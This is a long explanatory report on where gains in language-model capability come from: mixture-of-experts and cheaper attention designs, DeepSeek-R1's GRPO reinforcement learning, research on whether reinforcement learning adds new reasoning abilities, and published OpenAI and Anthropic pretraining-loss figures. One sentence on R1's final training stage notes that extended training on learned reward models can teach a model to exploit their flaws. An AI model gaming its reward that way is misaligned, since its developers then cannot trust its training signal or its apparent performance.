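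The best design can also change with scale. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, designed by automated search, scored 66.2 on a language-understanding benchmark at its second-smallest size, against 65.3 for the standard transformer. At the largest size it scored 78.3, against 81.5. The standard transformer improved fastest with scale, though it was often not the best at a given size. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that takes less compute, improved especially slowly. Going from about 220 million to 740 million parameters cut its loss by about 3%, compared with about 8% for the standard transformer.

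Both studies found that a new architecture can change the relationship between loss and capability. In one comparison by Tay and colleagues, a mixture of experts had a lower loss than a standard transformer with similar compute (1.66 versus 1.75), but their scores on a language-understanding benchmark were nearly identical (74.1 and 74.0). Zhao and colleagues tested one change to attention that raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark accuracy by 16 points.

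### How mixture of experts saves compute

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward part with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router gives every expert a score and selects the few with the highest scores. The output is

y = Σ g_i E_i(x)

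where x is the list of numbers representing the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, g_i is a weight based on its score, and the sum includes only the selected experts. Training adjusts the router together with the experts. Developers also have to spread tokens across the experts, because otherwise a few can receive most of the text while the rest learn little.

Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Each token goes to 12 of them and to one additional shared expert that processes every token, so the model uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token. Training it on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual approximation, compared with about 10^23 if every token used every parameter. The hardware must still store all the experts, so the design does not save memory.

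### Estimates of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues based their 2-fold estimate on earlier studies and meant it as an upper limit for methods available by 2023. Some of those studies found less than a 2-fold gain, while one found a larger gain but did not match compute across the models it compared.

The earlier studies also addressed different questions. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared mixtures of experts with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, at the same total parameters, compute and data. The mixture of experts could still perform better if it used a suitable share of its parameters, but this comparison removes its main advantage, the ability to have more parameters without using more compute.

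Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and fitted a formula for the gain in compute efficiency over a dense model. It predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To check this, they trained Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, but the final losses differed by less than 0.01 and Ling-mini-beta had a slightly higher average benchmark score (45.5 against 44.0).

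Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimated that mixture-of-experts models are 20 times as compute-efficient as dense transformers at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40 times above 10^25. They fitted their formula to over 100 training runs with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. By the usual approximation for training compute, their largest mixture-of-experts runs used less than 10^20 FLOP, so the 40-fold figure is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude.

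The 7-fold and 20-fold estimates differ by more than they appear to, because they apply to different amounts of compute. At 10^20 FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formula gives only about a 4-fold gain. They attribute the difference partly to sparsity, since Krajewski and colleagues used 1/64 of the expert parameters at a time and their own basic design used 1/32. Tian and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, while Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout, which may have held back the dense models. The two groups also defined expert size differently.

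The 7-fold estimate is best supported at around 10^22 FLOP, because Tian and colleagues tested it directly near that scale. But it comes from a single pair of large models, and it counts only FLOP, not the memory needed to store the experts or the data moved between chips.

In both formulas, the gain rises slowly with compute. For the design with the 7-fold gain, it rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's gain over the LSTM rises 2.4-fold. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, likewise identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly provide a constant gain. A 2022 experiment suggested that the advantage disappears in very large models, but it trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which Tian et al. and Krajewski et al. both argue was too little for large mixtures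 of experts.

The share of progress since 2017 attributed to architecture depends on which estimate is used. The better balance between model size and data, which is a training change, accounts for 58% of the logarithmic gain over an early transformer at 2023 scale with the 2-fold figure, but 37% with a 7-fold figure. However, the 7-fold figure describes designs that mostly came after 2023, so it is more relevant to recent models than to those in the original estimate.

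### Cheaper attention

When a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text. Each layer usually has several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own keys and values. A model with 24 layers and 32 heads per layer, where each key and each value has 64 numbers, stores about 98,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for a million tokens takes up about 197 gigabytes.

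Grouped attention reduces the cache by letting several heads share keys and values. If 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, the cache shrinks to a quarter, or 49 gigabytes in this example. Latent attention instead stores a compressed list for each token, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes both as improvements on a 2019 method in which all heads shared one set. That method made long texts practical but reduced quality, and the later methods recovered most of the loss.

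With sparse attention, a model attends to only part of the stored text. DeepSeek-V4 first merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. In some layers, a small scoring network called an indexer then selects the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge the entries more heavily and attend to all of them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives figures for the smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The indexer selects 512 entries in each of 21 layers. In 20 other layers, each entry represents 128 tokens, so a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. The model also attends to the most recent tokens without merging them.

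With a million tokens of context, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a later model, describes further savings from sharing cache entries between layers. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as in the company's first model. Lengthening the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. Part of the memory saving comes from storing numbers with 4 bits each, which is not an architectural change.

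Some developers combine standard attention with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens, much like the hidden state of a recurrent network. State-space layers, such as those in Mamba, also keep a fixed-size state. The summary can lose details, so these hybrids keep some standard attention layers that can look up individual tokens. Solar Open 2, a South Korean model, has three linear-attention layers for every standard one. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model can process a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation of a design with only standard attention.

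Only about 2.3% of Solar Open 2's parameters started from the weights of Solar Open 1, because the new design differed too much for the developers to reuse more.

### Capability, cost and reinforcement learning

These savings do not by themselves make a model more capable. Before post-training, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash performed about as well as the larger V4 model in tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, with only a third as many parameters. Its pretraining took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation, compared with 10^25 for the larger model. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the new attention design, because the newer model was also trained on more tokens (45 trillion against 33 trillion) and DeepSeek attributes part of the result to better training data. For post-training, DeepSeek reports changes to the data and tasks but no new algorithms.

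Attention that uses less compute can still raise capability indirectly, by allowing more reinforcement learning with the same compute. To train a model to reason, developers have it write many long answers to each problem and reward the good ones. Suppose that, at 50,000 tokens of context, attention uses as much compute per token as the rest of the network. An answer of 100,000 tokens with no prompt then takes about 18 times as much compute as one of 10,000. Reducing attention's compute tenfold cuts the total for the longer answer by 45%, so developers can generate 1.8 times as many answers of that length with the same compute.

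The effect on memory can be larger. A system with 100 gigabytes free for the cache could write only two 100,000-token answers at once if its cache were as large as the one in DeepSeek's first model. With the main cache of V4.1-Flash, it could fit more than 1,000, though other limits would probably apply first.

The *DeepSeek-V4* report says that the computation required by standard attention fundamentally limits long reasoning, and that the new design makes more long reasoning feasible. Forethought considers reinforcement learning on reasoning probably the largest single leap in AI performance in recent years. Some of that gain may depend on earlier changes to attention, even though it appears during training. To measure how much, researchers would need to give the same reinforcement learning budget to two models that differ only in their form of attention.

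### Is a new architecture needed?

Some researchers think that more efficient versions of the transformer will not be enough. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, founded Core Automation, which is looking for a new architecture. They explain their case in an interview covered by a Chinese report, 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026).

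Tworek once believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last thing needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. But he found that better benchmark scores did not fully translate into reliable performance on real tasks, which are vaguer and keep changing. He thinks this is because models largely stop learning once they are released. A model can use new information in its context, but loses it when the context ends or is compressed. Further training can make the model retain the information permanently, but it requires a lot of data and can damage existing abilities. Tworek wants an architecture with a built-in way to learn from experience after release.

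Anil's main objection is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and about a hundred, which limits how many sequential steps of calculation it can perform before producing a token. Writing out a chain of reasoning adds steps, since each new token involves another pass through the network. Anil sees this as a patch for a design weakness, and a slow one, because the model has to write the tokens one at a time. Neither founder insists on abandoning the transformer completely.

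The case for keeping present designs is that they are still improving. The standard transformer scaled better than its rivals in Tay and colleagues' tests, and few of the later modifications helped in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matched leading closed models on several tests of multi-step computer work after post-training with established algorithms. It still trailed much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, which suggests that a larger model could close some of the gap. Having models write out their reasoning also works, and more efficient attention reduces the computation this requires.

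Much of the disagreement is about whether a long context can replace learning in the weights. DeepSeek describes efficient long context as a foundation for research on models that learn continuously. At 890 bytes per token, the main cache for a million tokens takes less than a gigabyte, so a system could keep a long record of its work. Such a record weakens Tworek's objection about lost information, but it does not necessarily give a model a new skill. A stronger test would compare a model that learns after release with a transformer that developers regularly retrain, giving both the same total compute and tasks that neither had seen.

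### What leading labs do not publish

OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in detail in 2020, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish full designs of their leading models. Outsiders generally do not know how many parameters these models have, what share of the parameters is used for each token or what form of attention the models use. Reports on open models show which designs work, but not whether the strongest models use them. Researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the difference between two closed models comes from architecture and how much from data or training.

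Unpublished improvements could be large. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find ways to use compute more efficiently. He put most of these gains at about 1.2-fold, some at about 2-fold and a few at about 10-fold. He guessed that together they improve efficiency about 4-fold a year, a figure that covers both changes to the model and more efficient use of hardware.

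The essay argues that such a rate is implausible over many years and probably counts some hardware gains twice. Its own guess is that changes to the learning algorithm, including architecture and optimisers, have improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and methods for handling long texts. That guess is based on published methods, and a single secret change of the largest kind Amodei described would improve efficiency more than all of them combined.

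## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by further training an existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without changing its architecture. The company published the method, the cost and the scores at each stage. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, it also let outside scientists examine the models for publication in Nature, which AI companies rarely do. R1 is therefore the best documented case of a large gain from training alone.

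DeepSeek-V3-Base is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and then built two reasoning models from it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone and R1 through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

### How the method works

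DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model compete against its own other attempts at the same problem. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it, each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem. The prompt tells it to reason first and then give a final answer, but not how to reason.
2. A program checks each answer by a fixed rule. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs the model's program on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. There is also a reward for keeping to the required format.
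3. The program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. An update to the weights makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The score in the third step, called the advantage, is

A = (r − mean) / sd

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) are those of the group. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Ignoring the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so the method pushes hardest towards rare successes. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

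The update also has a limit. Let ρ be the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. If ε is 0.2 and A is 1.73, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 increases this term from 1.73 to 2.08, and raising it further adds nothing. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with a newer one from time to time.

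An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, called a value network, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO omits this network, which saves memory and compute. With careful tuning, PPO came close to GRPO on a mathematics test, so the choice of algorithm probably explains little of R1's gain in capability. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and it could not train a reliable enough value network.

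### What changed in R1-Zero

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a number. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the version in Nature, reports that accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The first version of the paper gave a final score of 71.0%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

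The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent as the model rechecked its work more often. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. Around then, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the final score therefore depended on how much the model was allowed to write.

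The AIME 2024 problems were public before DeepSeek finished collecting its pretraining text. The company removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but it acknowledges that paraphrases may have remained. Memorisation is still unlikely to explain most of the gain, because R1 solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which appeared after its training.

R1-Zero improved most on hard reasoning problems. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, it scored 88.8%, against 87.1% for the base model. R1-Zero's score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, fell from 58.6% to 46.6%.

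### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek returned to the base model and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 in the table are the intermediate versions.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024, % | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | IF-Eval, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
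| R1-Zero | RL directly on the base model | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of long worked answers | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned again, on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 |

The worked answers used to train Dev1 came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, had people rewrite some in a more natural style, and used a language model to produce more in that style. The set was small, and Dev1 was much weaker than R1-Zero at mathematics.

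The most informative row is Dev3, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the original base model on a mixture of correct answers from the RL-trained model and examples of other tasks, such as writing. Dev3 matched R1-Zero on AIME without reinforcement learning on its own weights. Once one model had found good solutions by trial and error, ordinary fine-tuning could pass the benefit to another copy of the network.

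The last stage mainly improved general helpfulness. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. DeepSeek used learned reward models for requests without checkable answers, but only for hundreds of steps, because longer training can teach a model to exploit the reward models' flaws.

ARC Prize scored R1-Zero at 14% and R1 at 15% on ARC-AGI-1, its benchmark of abstract puzzles. Together with the AIME results, this suggests that reinforcement learning alone produced most of R1's general reasoning ability. Programming is an exception, since R1's contest rating was almost 600 points higher than R1-Zero's.

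### The cost beside that of the base model

DeepSeek reports that producing both models took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1, and 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000. These figures exclude the base model's training and the earlier experiments on smaller models.

Pretraining the base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). An H800 can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP a second at 16-bit precision, so 147,000 GPU hours is at most about 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16% of the pretraining compute. The true share is probably much smaller, because chips run far below their peak speed when they generate text one token at a time.

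Reinforcement learning has not always used this little compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that the compute OpenAI used for reasoning training grew about tenfold between o1 and o3. It noted that at this pace, reasoning training would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs use in total, and its growth would then have to slow.

### Changed weights and longer reasoning

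R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME both because its weights changed and because the new weights led it to use far more inference compute. Researchers could measure the strength of AlphaGo Zero's network without search, but R1's reasoning is part of the text it writes, so there is no equally clean way to remove it.

Extra inference compute did little for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, when DeepSeek compared it with R1 on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8%, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, even though this used about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1 used. On AIME 2024, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

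Extra computation alone was therefore not enough. A model that reasons at length can notice an error and try another approach, while separate attempts cannot build on one another. But GPT-4o is a different network with different pretraining. A vote among answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base, using the same total number of tokens as R1-Zero, would better isolate the effect of the new weights.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg tried to measure how much of the gain came from reasoning training and how much from inference compute. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it can run with or without extended reasoning on the same weights, and they assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They attributed the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended reasoning to the training, and the further improvement from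 turning on extended reasoning to inference compute. Each accounted for roughly half of the compute-equivalent gain. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2.

Even this comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of training and inference compute. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the share of the gain attributed to training includes the effect of some extra inference compute. Extended reasoning multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20, and larger token allowances tended to bring larger gains, so the shares also depend on the allowance chosen. Anthropic may have made other changes between the two models.

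### Did reinforcement learning create new abilities?

R1-Zero could solve many problems that its base model usually got wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model new ways to reason or helps it use what it learned in pretraining more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try,

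pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of its tries. Training raises the rate for one problem to 50% and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy on the first try rises from 2% to 25%. But with 128 tries at each problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and image-based problems, mostly using models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better on the first try, but the base models solved more problems when allowed tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 tries was about 9 percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter base model than for its RL-trained version. During one training run, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from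 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

Lucky guesses do not explain these results. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 very hard but solvable problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Distillation gave a different result, as a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's answers beat its base model at every number of tries. The test can therefore detect new abilities when a model gains them.

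However, the study did not test R1-Zero or its base model, which is much larger than the models it did test, and most of the study's RL runs were small compared with R1-Zero's. An ability that appears once in 256 tries is also of little use to someone who cannot tell which answer is right. Reinforcement learning can make such an ability usable even if it adds no new ones.

One reply is that the training runs were too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reports improvements of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These gains show that prolonged training remains useful even in a small model, but they are weak evidence of new abilities, because a model can also raise its scores by using abilities it already has more reliably.

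*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable. Others became unsolvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The paper attributes the losses to too much training on problems the model already solves fairly often. When the researchers updated the model only on the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight tries, it solved more problems within 256 tries than the base model did.

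Chance explains some of this movement. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 23% chance of solving it in 256 tries, so the problem can appear to become solvable even if the model has learned nothing. But chance alone should not produce a net improvement, so the experiment with the hardest group is better evidence that training extended what the model could do.

Two other studies used very small models and found that reinforcement learning mostly drew out abilities the models already had. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a model with about a billion parameters through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. Its first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Given 256 tries per problem, it solved 94.5% of the problems at the start and 96.9% at the end, so coverage grew slightly, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Simple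 classifiers using the model's internal activity became no better at detecting reasoning errors, which Bangera and Gupta take as a sign that its understanding had not changed, though with first-try accuracy up only 3.3 points, there was little change to detect.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5% of them with a single random sample and all 29 within 64 samples. In another experiment, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking, which ignores formatting. The researchers count this as a modest real gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger improvement in formatting.

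Evidence from inside the network is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, patterns of activity that can correspond to particular behaviours. Thirteen features had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning built these behaviours from scratch, while most of the others they studied already existed and grew stronger. However, the lack of a measurable link early in training does not prove that a feature was absent.

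The two positions may be closer than they look. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors compound over a long chain of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 30-step solution about once in 44,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 21% of attempts. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore let a model solve problems that it almost never solved before.

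On that account, each side has described part of the same process. For short problems like those in GSM8K, making each step more reliable mostly improves the first try, because the model would have found the answer in many attempts anyway. The difference should be greatest on long problems and in large training runs, which these experiments with small models hardly tested.

### What the base model has to bring

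AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because every game of self-play had a winner. A language model with random weights would essentially never write a correct solution, so GRPO would have nothing to reward. Rare successes also help little. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, only about 2% of its groups of 16 answers contain a correct one, compared with 81% if it solves the problem once in ten tries.

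DeepSeek encountered this limit in its early experiments. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a dense model with 7 billion parameters or a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. As their answers grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves instead of making progress. The method worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters.

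DeepSeek later applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Pretraining on relevant material may therefore partly make up for a smaller network.

*DeepSeek-R1* says that V3-Base's pretraining text also contained much mathematics and code, including many examples of worked reasoning, and that some web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add synthetic data on purpose. R1-Zero therefore had no separate stage of training on worked examples, but its base model had already been trained on many. Copying the output of earlier reasoning models was not essential, however, since Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before o1, the first reasoning model.

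Small models improved more from fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs than from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples from R1.

R1's gain was partly due to pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 15.6% to 77.9% with a small fraction of the base model's training compute, but the same method had done little for weaker base models.

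### How much compute was reasoning training worth?

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Davidson and colleagues reviewed a range of post-training techniques. Most produced gains of more than fivefold, but many helped only with particular tasks. Ho and Berg applied a similar measure to reasoning models, which improved results on a wider range of tests.

Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate the compute-equivalent gains of reasoning models over GPT-4o. On a set of difficult science questions, o1's gain was about 9. Across other benchmarks and pairs of models, including the two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models in their comparison probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they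 were built on.

The estimate is rough because it relies on few data points and on guesses about which earlier model each reasoning model came from. Later GPT models also had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute, which would make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was. The gain also varies by benchmark. With the largest allowance for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on the science questions.

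Ho and Berg could not make the same estimate for R1 because too few DeepSeek models had suitable data. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built from the same base, is a misleading baseline because DeepSeek trained it partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1, which gave it some of the benefit of reasoning training. ARC Prize treated V3's score of 39.2% on AIME 2024 as R1's starting point. R1 scored 41 points higher than V3 on that test and 64 points higher than the base model.

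Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning training was plausibly a larger advance than the transformer or mixture of experts, at least on the benchmarks they used. This is reasonable for mixture of experts, where the best-supported estimate of the gain is about 7-fold, but doubtful for the transformer, where Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 350-fold at 2023 compute levels. Their figure measures text prediction and relies on a long extrapolation, so it is still uncertain whether reasoning training or the transformer was the larger advance.

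Reasoning training may also have sped up progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models' scores on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The timing fits only loosely, since o1 did not appear until September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

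## Pretraining loss and capability at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

DeepSeek released both R1 and its base model, so anyone can compare the two. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their base models private, but in late 2026 both companies published the pretraining loss of their models over several years. OpenAI's loss barely changed between early 2023 and late 2025, while its models became far more capable, so most of that improvement probably came after pretraining. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, and outsiders can only partly explain why.

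### What the loss figures measure

OpenAI's figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a 22 November post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI tested every model on the same set of code, taken from its own codebase and held out of training.

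GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 had 0.732. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, which is one reason these losses are much lower than those in experiments with web text.

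Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If two models have the same loss but one is much more capable, the difference probably comes from post-training or inference compute.

The loss figures cannot separate the effects of architecture and training, because a better design, better text and a larger training budget all lower the loss. Loss can also stay constant despite progress, because a developer that finds a more efficient method can use it to build a smaller, cheaper model with the same loss. OpenAI no longer publishes the sizes of its leading models, so outsiders cannot check how often it has done this.

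### Nearly constant loss from 2023 to 2025

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger than its predecessors.

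Benchmark scores rose steeply over the same years. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) compares GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, a model without reasoning training that OpenAI had released four months earlier. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, against 46.4% for GPT-4.1. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%. Epoch AI found large gains on the prominent benchmarks of the time from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although pretraining loss hardly changed over most of the second period.

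The gains were uneven. On one test of factual writing, the reasoning model o3 had an error rate of 6.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for the later GPT-5.

Kaplan compared the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses the values that 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) took from the two companies' charts.

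| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly identical loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, also with almost no change in loss. Better pretraining still helped, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o and neither had the reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3. But GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, despite having a clearly lower loss.

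Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. To estimate the gain from reasoning training, Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with further training. The equal losses support this assumption but do not prove it, because two different base models can have the same loss.

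Anthropic's models with lower loss did not always score higher in 2026 either. An unreleased model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher loss, 0.243, but scored 177.4. Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest loss of the three, 0.237, and the highest score, 179.4.

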